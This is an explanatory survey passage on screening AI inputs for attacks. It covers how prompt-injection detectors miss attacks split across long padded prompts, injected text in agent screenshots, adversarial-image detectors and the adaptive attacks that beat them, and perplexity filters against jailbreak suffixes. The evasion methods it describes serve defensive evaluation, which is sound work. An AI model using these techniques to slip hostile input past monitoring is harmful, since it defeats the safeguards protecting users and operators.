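Neither service receives much information about the application's purpose. "Give me the delivery address for order 4471" is routine from a courier's dispatcher but suspicious from a stranger in a shop's chat window. The Prompt Shields request has fields for a prompt and for documents, but none for the application's purpose. Cloudflare's custom topics let a customer supply a little of this context by naming subjects that are out of place in its application.

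An attacker can also disguise characters so that the detector and the guarded model interpret the same text differently. A simpler mismatch occurs when the model can process far more text at once than the detector can.

### Attacks longer than the detector's window

Many detectors are small models that read at most 512 tokens at a time, while the models they protect may accept hundreds of thousands. The usual workaround is to cut a long prompt into windows, score each one separately and block the prompt if any window reaches the threshold. This works only if at least one window contains enough of the attack for the detector to recognize it.

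In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on four openly available detectors. Three detect prompt injection: a DeBERTa model from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The fourth, IBM's Granite Guardian, detects toxic language. For each detector, the researchers kept only malicious prompts that it caught when they were short, so every miss comes from the added length. This left only 1,266 of 5,000 prompts for the larger Prompt Guard.

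They then split each prompt into fragments and padded the fragments with harmless text, without rewording the attack. The table shows the miss rates when each window held at most four tokens of the original prompt.

| Detector | Placeholder padding, fragment at end of window | Placeholder padding, tokens spread out | Novel as padding, tokens spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |
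| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 9% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The DeBERTa detector caught every attack padded with a repeated placeholder, so a test that used only artificial padding would have made it look immune. It missed nearly every attack when the padding came from *Pride and Prejudice*. With up to 16 tokens of the attack in each window, it still missed at least 36.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fluent prose around the fragments lowers the detector's score.

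An attack that evades every detector still fails if the guarded model cannot recover the malicious request from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave 200 of the padded prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised the malicious request every time. However, at least some of the answers were refusals, which they counted as recognition if the refusal referred to the specific request.

The study tested whether a model would act on the padded text, using two models with weak safety training, Qwen2.5-14B and Dolphin-2.9.3. It presents six selected cases and counts a case as a success if at least one model gave a cooperative or useful answer. All six met this standard, but some of the answers are poor. In a case about self-prescribing antibiotics, for example, the excerpt from Dolphin's answer discusses copyright law. The study provides strong evidence that padding defeats these four detectors, but much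 weaker evidence about how often a model with strong safety training behind them would then obey. It also did not test any of the commercial services, which may handle long text differently.

### Repairs and what they cost

Overlapping windows help catch attacks that fall across a boundary. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, overlap cut the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate from 60.5% to 49.5% when the fragments sat at the end of each window. When the tokens were spread out, the model still missed almost every attack, because moving the window does not put more of the attack inside it. Screening also takes longer with overlap, since a prompt of 8,192 tokens makes 16 separate windows of 512 tokens, but 31 if each window overlaps half of the one before.

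Another repair adds up weak signals. Zhou and colleagues calibrated a background level of 0.1093 on harmless padded prompts and counted only the part of each window's score above it:

eᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − 0.1093)

Here sᵢ is the score of window i. The repair adds up these excesses wherever at least two neighbouring windows exceed the background level, and flags the prompt if a total reaches 0.5. In the one worked case, three windows scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157. None reaches 0.5 alone, but their excesses of 0.2091, 0.2125 and 0.2064 add up to 0.628, so the repaired detector flags the prompt.

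That case was favourable. Many of the successful attacks in the same study scored between about 0.01 and 0.06, below the background level, so their excess is zero however many windows there are. The researchers call the repair preliminary and leave open how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it. They also propose joining the most suspicious fragments and scanning them again together, which would put the pieces of an attack back in one window but would require a second pass.

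The surest way to close the gap is to pass the guarded model only text that the detector has processed in one piece. With a 512-token detector, however, the model could not summarise a contract. A detector with a much longer window would avoid this, but it would usually need more computing power for each request. Customers can also cap prompt length. An example rule in Cloudflare's documentation blocks anything above 4,000 tokens, which would also stop many legitimate long documents. Because attackers commonly pad their injections, a second example blocks prompts above 3,000 tokens only if their injection score is below 50. This works only if the padded prompt still looks somewhat suspicious to the detector, and in the Prompt Overflow tests padding often made prompts look almost harmless.

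Splitting long text adds delay. API7's gateway checks the pieces one after another, with no cap on their number and no overall deadline. A report of 200,000 characters needs 20 calls to Prompt Shields, and if each takes a fifth of a second, the user waits four seconds before the model starts. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing. The customer also has to decide whether to refuse a request or let it through unchecked when a check fails or times out. API7 refuses the request by default, so a fault at Microsoft would also stop the chatbot.

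Microsoft's Spotlighting feature converts documents to Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. This measure does not depend on detecting an attack. It is off by default, and Microsoft warns that the conversion adds tokens, which can raise costs and push a large document over the input limit.

### Instructions inside screenshots

Some agents browse the web by looking at screenshots, so an attacker can put an instruction in an image, where a text detector will not find it. Extracting the text from the image first would only partly help, because an instruction like "Open the reviews tab" is harmless text and becomes an attack only if the user asked for something else.

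Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested whether models that can read images could tell when text in a screenshot conflicts with the user's instruction. They took 2,092 screenshots of real shopping, travel and entertainment sites, wrote harmless user instructions for each and added a line of text to the picture. In 62% of the 9,954 instruction-screenshot pairs, the added text was meant to divert the agent from its task. In the rest, it fitted the task or was unrelated to it. Six general-purpose models acted as guards. Each was given the instruction and the screenshot, and had to identify any conflicting text and mark where it was.

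| Model acting as guard | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged | Right text marked, among attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 27% | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52% | 13% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 18% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58% | 18% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 48% | 3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 60% | 12% | 12% |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the attacks, which were not written to fool any particular guard. The models were not commercial screening products, and a model trained for the job might do better. Lee and Choi also pasted the text onto the pictures instead of building it into the web pages, and used AI models to write and label most of the data, with limited human checking.

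A further test suggests that the guards react partly to how the text looks. Lee and Choi replaced each diverting command with one that the user's task called for, in the same place and style. GPT-5.6-luna rightly dropped 80% of its earlier correct alarms, while Gemma-3-27B dropped only 23%. The last column of the table shows that an analyst reviewing alerts with Llama-4-Scout's markings would usually look at the wrong part of the page.

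## Detecting small changes without seeing the original input

A screening service cannot measure a perturbation directly because it does not have the original input. When an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the guarded model labels it a gibbon, the service receives only the altered photograph, so it cannot subtract the original and compare the difference with a perturbation budget. If the photograph is unaltered, no separate original exists. In either case, the service has to rely on the picture it received and the model's response to it.

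### Why size alone would mislead

The size of the change would be a poor signal even if the service could measure it. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 brightness values, which researchers usually put on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves every value up or down by 2/255, the change has an L2 size of 2/255 × √150,528, or about 3.0. Harmless random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an L2 size of about 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9. The noise is also larger in L∞ distance, because among so many values it will almost always move at least one by 0.04 or more, while the attacker moves none by more than 0.008. The noise is larger by both measures, so a size limit strict enough to stop the attack would stop the noise too.

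The attack does more harm because of its direction. Suppose the model is only a weighted sum:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the n = 150,528 brightness values, and the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, each by ε. The output then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the rise is about 0.80εn. If each value is instead raised or lowered by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically moves by only ε√n. The attacker's change therefore moves the output √(2n/π), or about 310, times as far as a typical random change.

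| Change to the picture | L2 size | Typical movement of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 in every value, aligned with the weights | 3.0 | 942 |
| 2/255 in every value, random signs | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The fast gradient sign method aligns its changes in much the same way. The figure of 310 may not hold for a real network, though, because an image classifier is not a weighted sum with random weights.

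The size of an ordinary, non-malicious change is also a poor guide to its effect. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Brightening the photographs by 10% moved them by an average L2 distance of 19.1 and changed 2.8% of the models' labels. Saving them as JPEG files moved them only 9.3 but changed 21.7% of the labels. On a set of larger landscape and street photographs, rotating the pictures by two degrees moved them by 50.9, many times the size of the attack in the table.

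### Testing whether the answer moves

The main alternative is for the service to run the guarded model on both the picture and a slightly altered copy, then compare the answers. The copy might be blurred, have fewer colours or contain a little added noise. The model should still classify an ordinary photograph of a panda as a panda after a slight blur. An adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of small changes, and blurring may disrupt that pattern enough to change the answer.

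Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) developed a well-known version of this test in *Feature Squeezing*. They call each way of simplifying the picture a squeezer. One rounds the colours to fewer levels, which erases small changes spread over many pixels. Another, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the picture.

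A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. For each squeezer, the detector takes the L1 distance between the probabilities before and after squeezing, which means adding up the absolute differences. The final score is the largest of these distances:

score(x) = max over squeezers of ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

Here g(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the picture x. The score is 0 if no squeezer changes the output, and 2 if one of them shifts all the probability from one class to another.

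Suppose the model gives a picture a 5% chance of being a panda, 90% of being a gibbon and 5% of being something else. Applying the median filter changes these to 80%, 15% and 5%, a distance of 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. Rounding the colours instead gives 30%, 60% and 10%, a distance of 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.6. The score is the larger distance, 1.5. For ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at about 1.21, so their detector would flag this picture.

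They chose each threshold so that no more than about 5% of ordinary pictures would exceed it. The detector then caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 91% of the examples from each of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. It caught only 43% of those from the fast gradient sign method and 64% of those from a version that repeats the method in small steps. The attacks that minimize the change were among the easiest to catch, perhaps because a change that is only just big enough to fool the model stops working after slight smoothing.

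All of these tests were static. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee success against an adaptive attacker, but they expected their method to make the attacker's task considerably harder. They also thought it was useful to detect failed attempts, since this could expose an attacker's search for a working attack before it succeeds.

To use this method, a screening service would have to run the guarded model on every altered copy, which requires more access than inspecting traffic does. HiddenLayer's original client, for instance, only forwarded inputs and answers. None of the vendors' descriptions covered earlier mentions running the model on altered copies.

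### How attackers got past feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of the detector that used colour rounding and the median filter as its two squeezers. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the model and the detector. They searched for a small change that fooled two copies of the model at once, one running on the altered picture and the other on its smoothed version.

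Colour rounding was harder to include in the search because it usually erases tiny changes to a pixel, leaving no signal about which changes help. So He and colleagues left it out and discarded any result whose final score was too high. For both the digits and CIFAR-10, they drew 100 pictures and excluded those the model already got wrong. The attack succeeded on all the rest.

On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals. The detector therefore rated the attacks as slightly less suspicious than the originals, and lowering the threshold would not have fixed that. It did force the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average L2 distance from 0.214 without any defence to 0.601, but He and colleagues still considered that small.

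Such distances depend heavily on how well the attack searches for small changes. In their figures, fooling the model through colour rounding alone took an average distance of 0.945, more than it took to beat the combined detector. Yet a picture that beats the combined detector will nearly always fool the model after colour rounding too, since a low score means that the squeezers hardly change the output. The first search must therefore have missed smaller changes that would have worked, so a published attack distance is an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs.

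Adding more detectors did not help much either. Warren He and colleagues combined three other detectors and rejected a picture if any one of them flagged it. An attacker then had to change a picture by a distance of 0.18 instead of 0.11. Pictures made to fool one detector often fooled the others.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) describes a simpler method. Existing attacks, run at stronger settings, also got past the joint detector with little visible distortion. The detector's good results in the static tests had therefore depended partly on the attack settings.

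### When the attack optimises for stability

In an October 2026 paper, Kalita and Singh apply the same idea with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two quantities: the share of the six changes that leave the label the same, and 1 minus the average shift in the model's confidence. They treat a low score as suspicious. If five of the six changes leave the label the same and confidence shifts by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.87.

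Kalita and Singh report results as an AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the static test, they ran a standard attack on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could change each value by up to 2/255, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83. The model's own confidence scored only 0.37, because the attack made the model very sure of its wrong answers. They had predicted before the test that consistency would beat confidence, and it did in every run. Measuring how far the six changes moved the network's internal representation of the picture worked better than either, with an AUROC of 0.91.

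They then wrote an adaptive attack for four of the networks. It was designed to produce a wrong answer and to keep that answer the same under the six changes, with a weight controlling how much the second aim counted.

| Budget (L∞) | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
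| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest weight, detection fell far below chance because the attacked pictures were more stable than clean ones. But more than 90% of those attacks failed to change the model's answer, so most of what the detector passed would have done no harm. A defender could also flag unusually stable pictures, although an attacker could then aim to keep stability within the normal range.

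The middle setting, with a weight of 1 and a budget of 8/255, is more worrying because the attack still succeeded 86% of the time while detection AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not show what share of successful attacks would pass at a particular threshold.

Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this one attack, an attacker can either fool the model or stay stable, but rarely both. They do not claim that the trade-off would hold under a stronger attack. When He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, they found changes that did both for every picture they attacked. The average L2 distance was 0.601, less than the roughly 0.87 that comes from changing every value of such a picture by 4/255. The models, detectors and budgets differ, so the comparison is not proof, but it gives a reason to suspect that a better search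 would do better than 6%.

The test is also slow. It runs the model seven times for each picture, and in Kalita and Singh's measurements that took about 8 to 15 times as long as a single run.

### A guarantee for small budgets

The other paper from October 2026 offers a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, which feature squeezing never had. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the margin, the gap between the model's highest and second-highest class scores. A wide margin means the model's answer scored well above every alternative.

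They also need a limit on how fast the scores can change. A model has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the list of scores by more than L times that distance. Using L2 distances throughout, the argument goes as follows:

1. On the original picture, the right class leads the wrong one by at least the original margin.
2. On the altered picture, the wrong class leads the right one by at least the new margin.
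3. The gap between the two classes has therefore swung by at least the sum of the two margins.
4. A change of size ε moves the list of scores by at most Lε, and the gap between any two scores can then swing by at most √2 × Lε.

Together these steps give the rule

new margin ≤ √2 × Lε − original margin

An attacker with a small budget must first use it to overcome the original margin, which leaves little to build a new one. A successful attack therefore leaves a narrow margin, which the detector looks for.

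The service never receives the original picture, so it cannot measure that picture's margin. To be safe, the detector assumes the margin was zero and flags every picture whose margin is below √2 × Lε. If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, the cutoff is about 0.71. This catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker used. But it also flags many unaltered pictures, because their margins are below the cutoff too.

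Most ordinary networks have no known, useful value of L, so the software estimates it by running its own small attack on the incoming picture and measuring how quickly the margin falls. A refined version also moves the picture in the opposite direction, towards a nearby point where the margin is widest. When L is estimated, the proof covers only attacks for which the estimate is high enough.

The table gives false-positive rates for a network designed to have L = 1, using the proven rule, and for three ordinary networks, using the refined estimate. In the main tests, the detector caught at least 99% of successful attacks on each network.

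| Budget ε (L2) | Network with L = 1, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 93.6% | 32.8% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 99.7% | 53.5% | 26.6% |

At the larger budgets on CIFAR-10, the detector comes close to flagging every picture, which would catch every attack without telling attacks from clean pictures. The budgets are also smaller than they look. An L2 budget of 1.0, spread evenly over a picture 224 pixels square, allows a change of about two-thirds of one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. The 2/255 attack in the earlier example has an L2 size of 3.0, three times the largest ImageNet budget in the table. When Zhang and colleagues tried a version for L∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, it caught every attack at 2/255 but flagged 90.5% of clean pictures.

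The detector offers no guarantee against changes larger than its declared budget. Such a change can push a picture well into the wrong class, where the margin is wide again, so the detector may not flag it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misses some of these attacks.

They also tested an adaptive attacker who tried to make the margin for a wrong answer as wide as possible within the budget. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of attempts both fooled the model and escaped the refined detector. The proof covered only 12% to 33% of the successful attacks in that test. A more cautious estimate of L raised this to more than 90% but caused more false alarms. The attacker did not try to corrupt the estimate of L, for example by looking for pictures around which the margin falls misleadingly slowly. That estimate is the obvious next target because the guarantee for ordinary networks depends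 on it.

Owners who can retrain their model can reduce the false alarms by training it on adversarial examples. For VGG16, this cut the false-positive rate at a budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered picture is only somewhat easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Anyone with a detector that works at distance ε could use it to build a classifier that works at distance ε/2, although the classifier would be too slow to use.

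In the proof, the detector and the guarded model form one system, which either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust on an original picture x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- For every picture within distance ε of x, it either rejects the picture or gives it x's correct label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, producing an altered picture x̂. The new classifier receives x̂ and must find the right label without access to x. It first gives x̂ to the detector and uses x̂'s label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

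This always gives the right answer when the detector is robust on x:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
3. The search may find some other picture, x′, instead. Getting from x to x̂ takes at most ε/2, and getting from x̂ to x′ takes at most another ε/2, so x′ is within ε of x.
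4. The detector accepted x′, and every accepted picture within ε of x has the correct label. The classifier's answer is therefore correct.

The same reasoning applies to every picture on which the detector is robust. If the detector is robust on 75% of pictures at distance ε, the classifier is right on at least 75% of them against any attack at distance ε/2. But the number of pictures within even a small distance is astronomical, and no known method can reliably search them all for a modern network.

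Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a code can detect any two errors in a message, the valid messages must be far enough apart that a receiver can correct any one error by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. If computing time is unlimited, the option to reject a picture therefore roughly doubles the distance at which a defense can be robust.

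### What the reduction implied for published detectors

The result gives a way to check a detector's claims without attacking it. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into the classifiers they implied, then compared those with the best robust classifiers available. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was better than any that researchers had built.

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, but the ImageNet results for feature squeezing, one of the 12, implied a classifier that would be right at least 67% of the time against L2 changes of 0.5. The best known classifier was right 54% of the time. For another detector, tested on CIFAR-10, the implied figure was 75% and the best known was 30%.

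The most likely explanation is that the detectors' tests were too easy. Most of the papers had used static attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they held against every attack within the budget. Some had tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. One detector for handwritten digits was reported to catch at least 95% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between one digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a real 8 and stay within budget, and no detector could flag that 8 without also flagging 8s that weren't attacks.

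The check subtracts three published numbers from 100%: the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the model's ordinary error rate. The result is a lower limit on the share of pictures on which the results imply the detector is robust. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.5 raise no suspicion, because a detector that rejects 93.6% of clean pictures cannot be robust on more than 6.4% of them.

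Their ViT-B/16 result is more striking, with a false-positive rate of 26.6% and a miss rate of 0.7% at a budget of 1.0. If the model gets about 20% of ordinary pictures wrong, the implied classifier would be right at least 53% of the time at a distance of 0.5. That roughly matches the best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison, even though that classifier was trained to resist attacks and ViT-B/16 was not. The result may be sound, but it was measured against a standard attack and deserves a harder test.

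### What it does not rule out

The reduction does not prove that any of the 12 detectors fails, because the slow classifiers they imply might exist, and more computing power might make classifiers robust. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits today's robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. Stronger attacks have since broken some of the detectors he examined.

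It also leaves room for useful detectors. A fast detector could match the accuracy of the best classifiers against changes twice as large, and defences with mathematical guarantees have nearly achieved this. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against L∞ changes of 4/255, and a separate, efficient detector had 37% against changes of 8/255.

The theorem covers the worst attack within a given limit on the size of the change, so a detector that fails against that attack may still catch weaker ones. The theorem also assumes that the system evaluates each picture on its own, so it doesn't apply to systems that compare a request with earlier ones. It still applies to detectors that score how far a picture is from normal data, because that score depends only on the picture.

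Finally, the proof works only for distance measures under which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Stickers and printed patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which does not have this property, and Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches. The theorem also does not cover prompt injections that have no original version.

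## Scoring how unusual an input looks

Anomaly detection needs only a sample of ordinary traffic, without examples of attacks or an original version of the input for comparison. It relies on attacks being different from normal data. When they are, it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. It misses attacks that look ordinary and raises false alarms on legitimate inputs that look strange.

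### Distance from the normal cloud

For pictures, a common place to measure strangeness is inside the guarded model. Before an image classifier chooses a label, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers called features. The features of ordinary panda photographs form a cloud, and a detector can measure how far a new picture lies from the centre. The cloud is rarely round, so the same straight-line distance can be normal in one direction and very odd in another. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

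d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new picture's list of features and μ is the average list for normal pictures. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how closely the features rise and fall together.

Suppose there are only two features, a and b, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. A picture that is high on one is then usually high on the other. The formula becomes

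d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

Pictures at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the centre in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag only the second picture. Neither of its feature values is unusual alone, but normal pictures almost never have both together.

In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) credit Lee and colleagues with a 2018 version that fits a separate cloud to each class. A picture passes if it lies close enough to any of these clouds. An attacker who wants a panda labelled as a gibbon can therefore try to move the picture's features into the middle of the gibbon cloud.

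### Perplexity, and how a long prompt dilutes it

For text, a detector can calculate perplexity from the probability that a language model gives each token in light of the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If every token has the same probability p, the perplexity is 1/p. Text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 therefore has a perplexity of 10.

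Perplexity filters work especially well against one kind of jailbreak, in which an attacker uses software to find a string of tokens that gets a model to comply with a forbidden request. The attacker adds the string, which is usually gibberish, to the end of the request. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

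Suppose a garbled suffix has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0005. Alone, it scores 2,000. If it follows 180 tokens of ordinary text, the whole prompt scores

exp(0.9 × log 10 + 0.1 × log 2,000) ≈ 17

A threshold of 1,000 would miss this prompt by a wide margin, but lowering it to 15 would flag a lot of benign writing. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that real jailbreaks also evade averaged perplexity when their garbled part is short compared with the rest of the prompt.

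The usual fix is to score short windows separately, as with prompts too long for a detector. If windows are ten tokens long, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one window, which scores 2,000. A ten-token suffix split evenly between two windows would raise each score to only about 141, so the best window length depends on the attack.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both filters on five chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set each threshold at the highest score in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, so by design neither filter would stop requests like these. The windowed filter caught every prompt with a garbled suffix, and the plain filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others. The plain filter probably did so well because the requests were short, leaving little ordinary text to dilute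 the suffix.

Scoring prompts in windows increased false alarms on average, raising the share of ordinary instructions flagged from 6.3% to 8.9%. With one model the share rose from 5.7% to 16.2%, while two others flagged slightly fewer prompts than before. Some increase is expected, because a 200-token prompt has 20 windows and any one of them can set off the filter. If 0.5% of harmless windows scored too high, independently of one another, about 9.5% of such prompts would be flagged. A part number or a line of code could be enough to set off the filter. Jain and colleagues judged that refusing one honest request in ten would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

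Jain and colleagues also tested attacks that searched for a suffix that was both effective and predictable. With a moderate weight on predictability, the attacks almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. At that weight, the suffix was hardly more effective than no jailbreak at all. Shorter suffixes did better. At ten tokens, the attack worked 52% of the time and 32% passed the windowed filter. They attributed the filter's resilience partly to the weak search methods then available for text, and left open whether better methods would overcome it.

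*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that perplexity perfectly separated garbled suffixes from natural prompts until the attacker optimised the suffixes against the filter. The optimised suffixes had much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

An attacker can write a fluent hostile instruction without such a search. A request to forward the customer list to an outside address is about as predictable as other office prose, so its perplexity would be near 10 whether the filter scored the whole prompt or one window at a time. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks from public sources and audited several defences on six openly available models. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 test records.

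The zero is less surprising than it looks, because Pratap and colleagues defined the jailbreaks they studied partly by their ordinary perplexity, and Alon and Kamfonas recommended the filter only for statistically unusual strings. Still, the prompts were already in circulation, and nobody had needed to tune them to beat the filter, because people who write attacks by hand produce fluent text without extra effort.

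### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested the same assumption on images, using ten detectors from seven recent papers. They first ran a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors. The table shows one CIFAR-10 result for each kind of signal.

| Signal | Detectors | One result against an unaware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a second neural network trained to spot attacks | 3 | Caught 81%, but flagged 28% of clean pictures |
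| Principal components of the picture or of the network's inner layers | 3 | First stage caught 56%, but flagged 40% of clean pictures |
| Statistical comparison with normal data | 2 | Could not tell 10,000 attacked pictures from clean ones |
| Response to random changes in the network, or to blurring | 2 | Caught 95% |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even though the attacker was not trying to evade them. The detector in the first row had caught 99% of attacks from two simpler programs. It had apparently learned to recognize traces left by those programs, which were absent from a stronger program's attacks.

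One of the two statistical detectors measured how close a picture's features were to those of training pictures with the same label, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked pictures scored as more normal than their originals, so no choice of threshold could make the detector work.

The attack beat all ten detectors once it took them into account. The network with random changes was the hardest to beat. It resembles the stability tests that run a model on altered copies of a picture. On CIFAR-10, beating it required a change about five times as large as the one needed to fool an undefended network, but people still could not see the difference.

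The most instructive failure involved principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ranked from most to least variable. Earlier researchers had noticed that attacked images of handwritten digits had unusual values along the least variable directions, and this looked like a basic property of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the images' margins. The digit collection centres each digit on a larger blank square, so pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks changed those pixels slightly along with the rest.

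The detector had therefore picked up a peculiarity of the digit dataset, its blank margins. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such margins. Even on digits, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the edges unchanged. A Mahalanobis distance calculated on raw pixels could make the same mistake, because it divides by the normal variation, which is almost zero at the edges of the digit images.

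Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. Such a property may still exist, but a designer who finds a difference should check whether it holds for other data and other attacks.

### Testing a batch instead of a single picture

The comparison that failed on 10,000 photographs used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which asks whether two sets of pictures could have come from the same source. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that this statistic mainly picks up a shift in the average, whereas attacks also alter the spread of a model's features and their sensitivity to noise. Their detector, released in June 2026, tests for those two changes:

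1. The service keeps a reference set of clean pictures, collects a batch of new ones, and extracts the guarded model's features for both.
2. It compares how widely the two sets of features are spread.
3. It adds faint random noise to each picture 200 times and compares how the features move in response.
4. It combines the two comparisons into one number.
5. It pools all the pictures, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the number. It does this 100 times.
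6. If the real number is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, it raises an alert.

When the new batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the real split is like any other random split, so the service will raise a false alarm on at most about 5% of such batches. This guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks the test catches.

The next table shows the share of attacked batches that USAD caught. Each batch held 50 pictures, all adversarial, and the ranges cover five standard attacks.

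| Budget (L∞) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 22–81% | 14–75% |
| 2/255 | 84–100% | 31–100% |
| 4/255 | 99–100% | 97–100% |

The test performs well at 4/255, a change most people would not notice, but at 1/255 it misses many batches made up entirely of attacks.

Zhijian Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the detector and tried to keep its score low. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, USAD still caught 82% of batches of ten and essentially all batches of 20 or more. The spread comparison alone would have caught only 19% of batches of ten, down from 100%. The noise comparison was harder to suppress.

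A second adaptive attack did much better. It looked for the smallest change that would fool both the model and the detector, and USAD caught only 45% of its batches of 50. The average L2 change was 0.072, about a twelfth of what changing every value by 4/255 would produce. Zhijian Zhou and colleagues list 200 steps for this attack. They built the first adaptive attack on their standard iterative attacks, for which they list five. The 45% is therefore probably the better guide to how USAD would do against a patient attacker, though a recent detector that judges pictures one at a time caught none of the same attack.

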